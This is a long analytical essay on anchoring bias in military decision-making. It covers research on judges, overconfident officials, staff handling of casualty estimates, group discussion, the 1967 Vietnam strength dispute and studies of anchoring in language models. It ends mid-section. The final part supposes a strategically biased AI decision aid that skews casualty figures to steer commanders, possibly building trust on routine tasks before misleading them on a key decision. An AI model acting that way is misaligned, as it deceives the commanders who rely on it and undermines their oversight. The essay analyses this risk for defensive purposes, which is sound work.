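A listing price carries some information about a house, so moving toward it can be sensible, but the anchor in Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) carried no information about the case. Junior lawyers read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then threw dice to determine how many months on probation the prosecutor would demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give 3 or 9. Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006) reports that 79 percent of the lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, they nevertheless gave an average of 5 months after a 3 and 8 months after a 9, an anchoring index of 0.5.

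Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience did much the same in a companion experiment, although the instructions stated that the demand was a random number. In another study, a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges' sentences differed by almost 8 months, an anchoring index of about 0.36. Englich writes that the experienced judges were much more certain of their decisions than junior lawyers were, though the judges' sentences were just as biased.

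These experiments were small, with 52 people in the dice study and 39 in its companion. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, judgments differed by an average of 0.84 standard deviations among professionals and 0.94 among laypeople. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average difference was 0.49 among professionals and 0.64 among laypeople. The effect was therefore 11 to 23 percent smaller among professionals, but neither gap between the groups was statistically significant. The professionals and laypeople also mostly took part in different studies, with different cases and anchors.

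Publication bias probably inflates all these figures. Correcting for it lowered the overall difference between high and low anchors from 0.91 to 0.62 standard deviations. That is still a considerable effect, given that legal professionals have sentencing guidelines and rules of evidence.

### Rank, years of service and knowledge of the quantity

*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* argues that expertise reduces anchoring, but notes that earlier studies disagree. Some found less anchoring in experts than in novices, some found a similar amount, and some found more. One likely reason is that "expert" can refer to a person's position, their length of service or their knowledge of the quantity in question.

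Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that years of service produce knowledge only when people get prompt, accurate feedback on a task that is predictable enough to learn. A judge can pass sentence for 13 years without finding out what the right sentences were, because there is no way to measure that. Commanders have a similar problem, since they seldom learn whether a casualty projection was right.

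Knowledge of the quantity itself is more clearly linked to weaker anchoring. Wilson and colleagues found no anchoring among students who rated themselves as knowledgeable, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found less of it among people who felt they knew more. Both results rely on self-ratings, and nobody assigned the knowledge at random. People who feel knowledgeable may resist a number because they know the answer or because they wrongly think they do.

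Suppose a colonel and an engineer captain both see the projection of 120 casualties for the river crossing, and the best estimate given the minefield is 200. The colonel finds anything from 160 to 240 plausible, a range that higher rank does nothing to narrow. The captain has studied losses at mined crossings and finds only 190 to 210 plausible. If both adjust upward from 120 and stop at the first plausible figure, the colonel ends 40 too low and the captain 10 too low.

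Selecting officers for their resistance to anchors would not work either, since *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* (2025) again found that individual susceptibility scores had very low or zero reliability. A headquarters can more easily identify officers who know about mined crossings.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

Officials' confidence is a poor guide to what they know. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges and schools. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and many of the officers were at or near the rank of colonel. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

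Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 to 58 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Military and civilian officials showed the same bias, and it was about as large in a sample of the public who took one of the surveys.

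The surveys measured quick judgments, and slower analysis can produce different results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. The surveys also did not show participants a number before asking for an estimate, so they do not measure anchoring. They are relevant here because people's confidence in their own view affects how much weight they give a machine's estimate.

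Suppose an officer's errors and a simulation's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 200 casualties. The officer should give the simulation's estimate a weight of 0.5. If the officer believes that their own errors have a standard deviation of only 100, they will give it a weight of 0.2. If the officer's unaided estimate is 300 and the simulation's is 120, the overconfident officer settles on 264, while a well-calibrated one settles on 210.

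If the simulation left out a minefield and the crossing causes 280 casualties, overconfidence helps, because the officer's estimate is off by 16 instead of 70. If the simulation was right about a weak enemy and the crossing causes 140, the estimate is off by 124 instead of 70. Over many such cases, the overconfident officer would be less accurate on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of about 165, compared with 141 for the well-calibrated one.

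It also depends on the officer already having an independent view. An officer who reads the 120 first and arrives at 170 may be just as confident in the 170. Overconfidence then leads the officer to defend an estimate that the machine has already influenced, and the officer may dismiss later reports of mines because they conflict with what feels like personal judgment.

Friedman also found a bias toward believing whatever statement a question put forward. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent. A staff could check a plan the same way, by asking some officers for the chance that a crossing will succeed and others for the chance that it will fail. If the averages are 65 and 45 percent, the 65 is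 probably too high.

Some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes at the start of the survey reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph showing by how much. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see the material. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.250, which is better than either group. The training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the untrained group and that score. Almost all the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

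Such training should make officers who have formed an independent view trust it less and give more weight to a good machine estimate, but it could also lead them to give more weight to a bad one. They would need to apply the same caution to the machine's stated probabilities, because a simulation's 90 percent estimate can be as overconfident as an officer's.

### Time to work out the answer

More time could help officers who have something to calculate. Smith and Windschitl (2011), in *Biased calculations*, tested this with addition problems, which gave participants all the information they needed. In the first study, they analysed the answers of 72 University of Iowa students. Each student first said whether a sum such as 728 + 136 + 545 was above or below a number, such as 824 or 2,192, that the instructions described as randomly generated. The student then gave their own answer. The problem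 stayed on the screen for either 4 or 15 seconds.

Higher anchors led to higher answers under both time limits. The effect, calculated from the published statistics, was 0.44 standard deviations with a 4-second limit and 0.30 with a 15-second limit. The standard deviation here measures how much the anchors' effect varied from person to person. The difference between the two effects was only marginally significant.

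The second study tested 32 students with larger sums and more extreme anchors. The anchoring effect was 0.62 standard deviations when students had 5 seconds and 0.33 when they had 15, a significant difference. The difference remained significant after Smith and Windschitl removed every answer within 5 of the correct sum, so more time seems to have helped even the students who did not finish the addition.

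Smith and Windschitl suggest that people under time pressure calculate part of the answer and guess the rest, and that an anchor influences the guess by making large or small quantities come to mind. This may explain why Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no effect of time limits on general-knowledge questions, since a few more seconds help a student add three visible numbers but do little to help someone estimate the length of a river they know nothing about. The studies by Rosbach and Rastogi and their colleagues also used countdowns, but they provide weaker evidence because neither isolated the effect of time on anchoring.

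The addition problems suggest that a staff should use extra time to recalculate an estimate rather than consider whether it feels right. Suppose a brief projects 2,000 casualties for a force of 20,000 over 10 days, but the daily loss rate in its annex is 0.5 percent. An officer who redoes the multiplication gets 1,000 and finds the mistake, while one who spends the same minute considering whether 2,000 feels right may settle on 1,700. Extra time helps less when the loss rate itself is doubtful.

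### Money, consequences and warnings

Paying people for accuracy does little to reduce anchoring. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller effects in studies with incentives, but those studies may have differed from the others in many ways. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also included a new experiment, which did not confirm the benefit. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, likewise found no discernible effect of financial incentives across 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods.

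Paying participants a few dollars is a poor substitute for the stakes of a battle. Court records come closer, because real defendants serve the sentences. *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) examined felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, and estimated that judges gave sentences 13 percent longer after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. That would add nearly eight months to a five-year term. The effect was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge. A long murder sentence may have acted as an anchor, or the murder may have left the judge angry or afraid. Either way, the consequences for the defendant did not prevent an unrelated case from influencing the sentence.

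Warnings have not helped much either. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, warned students still gave estimates more than twice as high as those of students who saw no number. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists a failed 2021 replication of a finding that warnings reduce anchoring on numbers people generate themselves. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) then ran three replications with 657 people and found no evidence that warnings changed anchoring on either self-generated or supplied numbers. They also found no effect of cognitive load, which conflicts with the larger metastudy.

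The metastudy did find that debiasing reduced anchoring. Debiasing can involve more than a warning. The prompts that worked for Chapman and Johnson asked people to think of ways in which the item differed from the anchor. With only a warning, people have to guess how far the number has shifted their estimates. Friedman's training may have succeeded because its graph showed officials how large their error was likely to be.

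### When advice replaces "I don't know"

Before choosing a number, a commander can decide that nobody knows enough to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects that decision in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

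In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the rates of declining were 44 and 3 percent. In another experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although people with AI answered correctly only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those without it.

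In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. The following results come from the experiment in which this rule was repeated beside every question.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment rule | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment rule | 41% | 27% | 32% |
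| AI available, no payment rule | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment rule | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The stakes made people consult the AI less often and overrule it more, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a projection does on a briefing slide, 7 percent declined under the payment rule, compared with 39 percent without AI.

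Collins's objection to other experiments applies here too. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and those who had found AI useful elsewhere had some reason to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Most answers were words rather than numbers, so the experiments measured automation bias more than anchoring.

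The rise in confidence is still a concern for planning. An intelligence officer who has no projection might tell the commander that nobody can estimate losses until patrols have found the minefields. With a projection of 120 on the screen, the same officer may offer 150 and sound sure of it. The commander then has no estimate independent of the machine's and is not told that a patrol is needed.

Commanders may have stronger reasons to be careful than people playing for cents. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka and others which found that people relied less on faulty automation when they were held accountable for accuracy. But fear of blame differs from accountability for accuracy because it can push people toward one kind of error, as the Swedish officers' reluctance to lower a threat level shows.

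### Choosing who checks a projection

The best-measured reduction in anchoring comes from spending time on a calculation, which cut it by about a third in one of Smith and Windschitl's studies and by nearly half in the other. Knowledge of the quantity may help more, but its benefit is hard to quantify because researchers have mostly relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Professional status reduces anchoring by perhaps a tenth to a quarter, if at all, and payments and simple warnings have almost no effect. Experienced judges were more confident but no less anchored, and access to a faulty AI also raised people's confidence, even though it made them less accurate.

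A headquarters that wants to check the simulation's estimate of 120 should therefore choose the engineer who knows the loss records of mined crossings, and give that officer its inputs and an hour to rework them. If it asks the most senior officer present whether the figure looks right, that officer may only repeat the same number with more confidence.

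## How a first estimate travels through a staff and a group discussion

An officer can rework a projection only if its inputs and assumptions come with it. Several people in a headquarters usually handle a projection before the commander sees it, and any of them may leave them out when passing on the number.

### From a program's output to a planning figure

Suppose a program in a division's intelligence cell projects 800 casualties for a five-day attack. The full output gives a range of 300 to 2,500 and lists two assumptions: that the enemy has no reserve nearby and that a ten-day-old count of enemy artillery is still correct. The analyst has one line for this in the summary and writes "about 800 casualties".

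US Army doctrine has each staff section keep a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field. The estimate lists facts and assumptions separately and ends with conclusions and recommendations. The personnel section normally prepares the casualty estimate. In this example, it adopts the figure of 800 casualties and requests 800 replacements. The medical section assumes that one casualty in five will die, which leaves 640 wounded over five days, or 128 a day. If each patient needs a bed for three days, the field hospital needs 384 beds. The logistics section allows four patients per ambulance and plans 32 trips a day.

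At the briefing, the commander sees 800 replacements, 384 beds and 32 trips. The slides omit the enemy reserve and the age of the artillery count. The chief of staff has checked that the sections' plans fit together, which is part of the job, because a hospital sized for 800 casualties would be too small if the rest of the plan assumed 2,000. But plans based on the same estimate can fit together even if the estimate is wrong.

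James March and Herbert Simon called this process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). People draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on the conclusion instead of the evidence, so the recipients can't check the reasoning and have to decide how far to trust whoever did it. March and Simon considered this a normal part of running an organisation. A commander, for example, can't read every sensor report and still have time to command. The process also gives influence to the person who first turns the evidence into a conclusion, in this case an analyst with one line to fill.

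The later figures can look better founded than the first. The figure of 384 beds looks more exact than "about 800" because it was calculated, but the calculation started from the 800.

The plans also make the number harder to change. If a patrol finds the enemy reserve the day before the attack and the estimate rises to 2,000, the staff would need 960 beds by the same arithmetic. They would have to find 576 more and the transport to move them. An officer who resists the new estimate at that point may be anchored on 800, or may know that the extra beds don't exist.

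### When the first number fades and when it multiplies

The influence of the 800 depends on whether later sections add evidence of their own. Suppose three sections handle the figure in turn. Each has independent evidence that points to 2,000 casualties, and each passes on the average of 2,000 and the number it receives. The first section passes on 1,400, the second 1,700 and the third 1,850. Each step halves the weight of the original 800, so its final weight is one eighth.

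The anchor's effect would shrink even if the sections adjusted too little. If each weighted the incoming number at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the results would be 1,100, 1,325 and about 1,494.

Equal averaging gives the 800 too little weight. If the program's estimate and the three sections' estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best combination is the plain average of all four, 1,700. Repeated averaging instead gives half of the total weight to the last section. To reach 1,700, the second section would have to give its own evidence a weight of one third, and the third section would have to give its own a weight of one quarter. The successive estimates would then be 1,400, 1,600 and 1,700. The sections could choose these weights only if they knew how many separate estimates had already gone into the number they received, which a single figure doesn't show.

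In the second case, the sections have no evidence of their own and derive their figures from the first estimate, as the medical and logistics planners did. The total then stays at 800 however many sections handle it, though safety margins may shift it a little. If three sections each add 10 percent, the 800 becomes 1,065, and someone who sees only the sequence of figures could mistake the rise for new information about the enemy. Officers' reluctance to lower a threat level would also push the figure up.

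The greater danger is double counting. Suppose the program estimates 800 and the commander estimates 2,000, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 600. The best combination is the average, 1,400. But the commander has seen the 800 reflected in the work of the intelligence, personnel, medical and logistics staffs, and treats it as four separate estimates, which gives (4 × 800 + 2,000) / 5, or 1,040. The commander will also be too sure of this result, because an average of five independent estimates would have a standard deviation of about 268, while the actual standard deviation is about 495.

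This commander might not be anchored at all. Giving each of four estimates the same weight as one's own is sound if the four were formed independently, and the commander's mistake is believing that they were.

Real staffs fall between the two cases. A medical section may have its own tables of past losses but consult them only to confirm that 800 is plausible. The commander can check how independent the estimates are by asking each section what it would have estimated without seeing the 800, and on what evidence. If three of the four sections can't answer, the briefing contains only one independent estimate.

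### Anchoring in groups

After the briefing, the commander usually discusses the plan with the staff. Whether discussion weakens an anchor depends largely on how the group turns individual opinions into a decision. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer reviewed earlier experiments on many biases and found no general pattern in whether groups were more or less biased than individuals. They used a mathematical model of group decisions to show why the question has no simple answer.

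If five officers each have a 60 percent chance of holding an anchored view and the majority decides, the group has about a 68 percent chance of adopting that view, which is higher than each member's own chance. If a single officer who sees the error can convince everyone else, the group's chance falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Majority rule can also help. If each officer's chance of being anchored is only 40 percent, the group's is about 32 percent.

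Experiments comparing anchoring in groups and individuals are consistent with this. *Are groups ‘less behavioral’?* (Meub and Proeger, 2017) found that groups were less anchored than individuals on factual questions but had no advantage when estimating probabilities or prices. Across 15 questions, the anchoring index was 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals. On a factual question, someone may know the answer and be able to persuade the others. A casualty projection or a chance of success is more like the questions on which groups did no better, because nobody in the group can know the answer.

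*The effects of group decisions and group-shifts* studied people who decided alone, then in a group, then alone again. Anchors affected groups in much the same way as individuals, although discussion moved choices further from the anchor. In an inventory-ordering task in *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions*, groups of three anchored as much as individuals but made fewer errors.

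Those two results can both be true because pooling opinions reduces random error but not shared error. Suppose an anchor lowers each of five officers' estimates by 400 casualties, and the estimates also have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 500. Averaging the five estimates cuts the standard deviation of the random error to about 224. The anchor still lowers the average by 400, and the officers' closer agreement makes that harder to notice.

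A headquarters often has several numbers to consider, such as the program's projection, last month's losses and a figure from the corps above it. Whyte and Sebenius (1997), in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, studied judgments made with several anchors and found groups no less anchored than individuals. In the inventory task, by contrast, participants who could choose among several starting numbers tended to pick one closer to the best answer. A second number may therefore help if people can tell which of the two is better.

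In three studies, De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018, *The anchoring-bias in groups*) found that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. The anchors influenced individual members' preferences early on, and the studies found no evidence that they worked by distorting the information members exchanged. If staffs behave the same way, an estimate on slides sent out the evening before will already have influenced members' preferences when the meeting opens.

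Groups were less anchored when they had to account for how they reached their decision, and also when their members competed with each other. In a headquarters, requiring this account is easier than creating competition and less likely to do harm. Asking each section to explain how it arrived at its figure would also reveal which figures came from the 800.

None of these groups was a military staff, where rank affects who speaks and who yields. The closest evidence comes from a foreign policy study, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), which tested three biases that can make conflict more likely: reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it), reading hostile intent into another side's actions, and taking greater risks to avoid a loss. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided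 as equals, and more diverse groups did no better. The study did not test anchoring, so it only indirectly supports expecting anchoring to survive a commander's conference. It does count against the assumption that a hierarchy or a mixed group will correct its members' errors.

The order in which people speak could add a bias even if everyone reasons sensibly. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which group members announce their numbers in turn and the others update theirs after each announcement. In the model, the first speaker has a disproportionate influence on the final number.

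In a simple example with three officers, one believes the figure is 800 and two believe it is 2,000. They consider each other equally reliable, so each listener moves halfway to the speaker's figure. If the officer with 800 speaks first, the other two move to 1,400 before they speak, and the group never hears their original estimate of 2,000. After several rounds the group converges on about 1,314. If that officer speaks last, it converges on about 1,829. The average of the three original estimates is 1,600. In the final figure, the first speaker's original estimate has four sevenths of the weight, the second's two sevenths and the last's one seventh.

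Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched for established empirical evidence of this effect and found only anecdotes and hints from company boards. Real officers may also remember and mention what they thought before the first speaker began. But when a briefing opens with the program's projection, the projection takes the first speaker's place, and it stays fixed during the discussion while officers can move toward one another's views.

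Groups also tend to spend more time on information everyone already has than on information only one member has. Everyone in the conference has seen the estimate of 800, but perhaps only the engineer knows that the enemy laid mines last week. Unless somebody asks, the discussion may end before the mines come up.

### Enemy strength in Vietnam, 1967

An organisation can keep using an estimate after some of its own analysts have abandoned it. In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam, under General William Westmoreland, estimated enemy strength at just under 300,000, including regular troops, support troops, guerrillas, political cadres and part-time self-defence forces in the villages. Some of the counts of irregulars came from South Vietnamese estimates that the command had carried forward for about two years with little change. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, compared these counts with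 captured enemy documents and concluded they were far too low. The CIA came to favour a total of around half a million.

In August, while the agencies were negotiating a joint estimate, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington to argue for leaving out the self-defence forces. Counting them on the new evidence would produce a total of 420,000 to 431,000, compared with the 299,000 that the command had given the press. The command had been "projecting an image of success", he wrote, and reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher total.

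The estimate that the agencies agreed on in November put the enemy's military forces at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed political cadres separately and gave no number for the self-defence forces. Much of the drop from the old total came from this change in what the Americans counted, but a reader comparing the two figures might have thought that the enemy was shrinking.

The two years of nearly unchanged counts are consistent with anchoring, but also with a lack of time or documents for a recount. Anchoring explains the events of 1967 less well. Westmoreland's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, proposed a higher estimate that May and later testified that Westmoreland held it back because of its likely political effect. McChristian's analysts had therefore moved away from the old number when the evidence changed. The command kept its total below 300,000 by removing whole categories,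 which suggests that the number had become a limit on any estimate.

Westmoreland also had a substantive defence. Many of the self-defence forces were poorly armed villagers who stayed near home, and adding them to regular battalions could mislead a reader about the enemy's ability to attack. That argument was fair, but the estimate could have listed them on a separate line, as it did the cadres, instead of omitting their number.

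A machine estimate could also persist without any anchoring by the officers who use it. Once a division has briefed an estimate of 800 casualties to the corps, and the corps has repeated it to a minister, an officer who finds better evidence for 2,000 has to explain why the first figure was wrong. To tell anchoring from politics, a staff could ask its analysts for their private estimates. If these are still close to 800, anchoring remains possible. If the analysts privately say 2,000 and the slide still shows 800, the problem is politics higher up the chain of command.

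### When staff figures enter a language model's prompt

A planner can also paste the running estimates into a language model and ask what casualties to expect. If the answer is about 800, the commander may take it as a second opinion. But the pasted text already contained the 800, the 384 beds and the 32 ambulance trips, so the model's answer may be one more figure derived from the first estimate.

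The test closest to military planning is *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a study at the Naval Postgraduate School. Last gave eight language models the case of the Joint Common Missile, a program the Pentagon cancelled in 2004. The case file first presented the program's draft baseline, which allowed 48 months for development and put the price at about $108,000 a missile. It later gave an independent estimate, based on similar past programs, with a longer schedule and a price of $153,000. Each model answered a multiple-choice questionnaire 30 times.

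Seven of the eight models chose the baseline's schedule and cost every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the independent estimate. The models chose the baseline schedule and cost without any adjustment, which is Last's indicator of anchoring, in 219 of the 240 runs (91 percent). In an earlier study, 42 percent of the 31 acquisition professionals who answered the questions did the same.

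The comparison with the professionals is less precise than it looks, because Last had only totals for their answers, while the indicator depends on which answers the same person combined. The prompt also never changed, so the baseline was always the first number, the official number and the number supported by the most documents. Any of these three features could have produced the result. The models could only pick from a list, so their answers don't show how far they would have adjusted a figure if they could have chosen any number.

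Last suggests that the models favoured the baseline because more of the file supported it. The required delivery date and the funding plan both matched the 48-month schedule, and models cited them as reasons for choosing it. Nothing else in the file matched the independent estimate. If that explanation is right, the models made the commander's mistake of counting related documents as separate evidence, and a set of running estimates that all derive from one projection could lead to the same error. Seven models from several companies made 210 identical choices, which is also a reason not to treat agreement between models as confirmation.

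Some systems barely respond to a number that is clearly irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text, on a version of the experiment in which lawyers threw dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months when the prompt mentioned a dice total of 3 and 6.55 months when the total was 9. The 0.30-month difference gives an anchoring index of 0.05. Among the lawyers, the difference was 2.53 months. Jev could only choose sentences between 3 and 9 months, which limited how far any number could move its answer.

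Asking a model to review an existing figure is closer to staff work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded answers, sometimes with a prompt that included an earlier score. Seven of them gave lower grades with that prompt, by as much as 0.7 points. The prompt also framed the task as a revision, which had its own effect, so the earlier score caused only part of the shift. A planner who asks a model to "check the estimate of 800" also gives it a number and frames the task as a revision.

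*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) repeated an older experiment in which models bargain with copies of themselves and found that anchoring was still strong in the leading models of the time. A model's confidence may matter more than its capability. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were susceptible when their confidence was low, whether or not they were accurate. A model has little basis for confidence about casualties in an operation that nobody has carried out, so it may be most susceptible to the staff's number when the commander most wants an independent one.

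Models don't always follow a number in the prompt, however. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared how small open models and a crowd of human forecasters changed their probabilities after a news report. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement. Copying it would have matched the crowd's changes closely, so the models evidently didn't copy it. But their forecasts moved too little when news arrived, and giving them the whole series of reports instead of only the latest often made the results worse. These models were far weaker than those a headquarters would use today. If a stronger model also updated too little, it could repeat the 800 after reading that the enemy reserve had appeared.

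*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking the model for several estimates does not reliably correct the bias either. All the estimates would come from a model that had read the same figure of 800.

Unlike a commander, a model can start again without the anchor if the staff opens a new session and supplies the maps, force details and intelligence reports but none of the casualty figures. The staff can also measure the anchoring by running the request with documents based on 800 and again with documents based on 2,400. If the answers are 950 and 2,150, the anchoring index is 1,200/1,600, or 0.75. Because answers vary from run to run, the staff should repeat each version several times and compare the medians.

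A model can recover a deleted estimate of 800 casualties from the plans based on it. If it reads of 384 beds, three-day stays and a five-day attack, it can calculate that the staff expects 640 wounded, and adding the usual share of deaths gives 800 casualties. The planner therefore has to remove the figures for beds and ambulance trips as well, which requires someone who knows which figures were derived from the original estimate.

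## How much a biased decision aid could gain

The wrong figures in the earlier examples were accidents, such as a projection that left out a minefield or relied on an old artillery count. A strategically biased aid produces figures to steer a decision rather than to inform it. The cause could be its developer's aims, an adversary's tampering, or an unintended goal that the system acquired in training. An aid whose estimates run 20 percent low because its loss tables are out of date is inaccurate but not strategically biased, and a staff that discovers the error can correct for it. A strategic error changes with the decision at stake, so no fixed correction removes it.

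Such an aid gains from whatever weight commanders give its figures. That weight may come from anchoring, but well-founded trust works just as well.

### A decision with a casualty limit

If w is the weight on the aid's figure, the commander's final estimate is

final estimate = (1 − w) × commander's own estimate + w × aid's figure

Suppose a corps will approve an attack only if the commander expects fewer than 1,000 casualties. The commander's own estimate is 1,400, and the aid's unbiased estimate is 1,200. If the commander gives the aid's estimate a weight of 0.5, the final estimate is 1,300 and the attack is not approved. For the final estimate to fall below 1,000, the aid would have to report fewer than 600 casualties, less than half its unbiased estimate.

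With a weight of 0.14, the average in the forecasting tournament, the commander's own estimate contributes 0.86 × 1,400, or 1,204. That alone exceeds the limit, so even a report of zero casualties would not change the decision. A report could change this commander's decision only if its weight exceeded two sevenths, or about 0.29.

The table shows how low the aid's figure would have to be for commanders with different estimates of their own.

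| Weight on the aid | Own estimate 1,400 | Own estimate 1,100 | Own estimate 1,050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Impossible | Below 386 | Below 693 |
| 0.3 | Below 67 | Below 767 | Below 883 |
| 0.5 | Below 600 | Below 900 | Below 950 |
| 0.8 | Below 900 | Below 975 | Below 988 |

The distance between a commander's own estimate and the limit matters as much as the weight the commander gives the aid. A commander who starts at 1,050 and gives the aid a weight of 0.14 is easier to move across the limit than one who starts at 1,400 and gives it a weight of 0.3.

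Most decisions are not that close, which limits how much a biased aid could gain over many of them. Suppose that with an honest aid, commanders' final estimates would be spread evenly between 500 and 2,000 casualties, and that a biased aid understates every figure by 300. At a weight of 0.5, each final estimate falls by 150, which reverses the decisions that would have landed between 1,000 and 1,150, or 10 percent of all decisions. At a weight of 0.14, each estimate falls by 42, which reverses about 3 percent. In the reversed decisions, the plan was also only slightly over the limit.

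The formula uses a fixed weight, but the weight people give to advice varies with how far it is from their own estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had 27 students estimate distances between European capitals, then showed them advice that was 5 to 75 percent away from their answers. As the gap between advice and answer widened, the weight students gave the advice rose steeply and then slowly declined, while the absolute change in their estimates kept growing. When the advice was closest, students kept their own answer about 80 percent of the time, though they became more confident in it.

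The table therefore somewhat overstates the biased aid's gain at both ends. A figure of 940 is only about 10 percent below a commander's 1,050, and many commanders would not change their estimate. A figure of 590, which is 58 percent below 1,400, would still lower the estimate more than 900 would, but probably by less than a constant weight implies.

### Rare outcomes and exaggerated danger

A casualty estimate cannot go below zero, but it has no comparable upper limit. A biased aid can therefore shift a commander's estimate further toward stopping an attack than toward approving one. If the commander's own estimate is 900 and the aid's figure has a weight of 0.14, any figure above about 1,614 pushes the final estimate over 1,000.

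The difference is larger for rare disasters. Suppose a commander will cancel a crossing if the chance of losing a whole battalion exceeds 5 percent, and gives the aid's estimate a weight of 0.14. If the commander's own estimate is 6 percent, the crossing will be canceled even if the aid reports no risk, because 0.86 × 6 is 5.16. But if the commander's own estimate is 2 percent, a report of 24 percent is enough to cancel it, because 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 24 is about 5.1. Many commanders would question such a high figure and might give it less weight, though officers who fear blame for a missed warning might give a high figure more weight than a reassuring one.

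Rare outcomes also leave little evidence of bias. If the true chance of losing the battalion is 8 percent and the aid reports 2 percent each time, there is a 43 percent chance that ten operations will pass without such a loss. Bias in ordinary casualty estimates is easier to detect. If an unbiased aid's errors have a standard deviation of 300 casualties, its average error over nine operations has a standard deviation of 100, so a constant understatement of 300 would stand out.

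In a market experiment with experts and investors, *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) found that giving experts a reputation to protect reduced lies that investors could detect afterwards but had no effect on lies that the experts could still deny. A decision aid's good record on estimates that have been checked against events is therefore weak evidence about its estimates that can rarely be checked.

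### Trust earned on routine tasks

A commander who has seen an aid perform well on supply forecasts and minor operations has reason to give it more weight. In the earlier example of a commander whose errors were twice as large as the machine's, the best weight was 0.8. At that weight, the commander who starts with an estimate of 1,400 approves the attack if the aid reports fewer than 900 casualties. The aid would have to understate its honest estimate by just over 300, compared with more than 600 at a weight of 0.5. The higher weight is correct given the aid's record, but that record may not apply to a decision in which someone has a reason to mislead the commander.

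Economists have studied the same problem with human advisers. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. Advisers become credible by repeatedly being accurate and useful, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that credibility.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested this with a game in which one round mattered much more than the others. About 25 percent of the time, senders whose interests conflicted with the receivers' told the truth until the important round and then lied. That tactic had a higher expected payoff than the other tactics observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more careful in the important round. Because the players were people, the experiment shows how readily listeners extend trust from small matters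 to large ones, but it doesn't measure how often software would exploit that trust.

### What theory predicts when the commander knows the aid's interest

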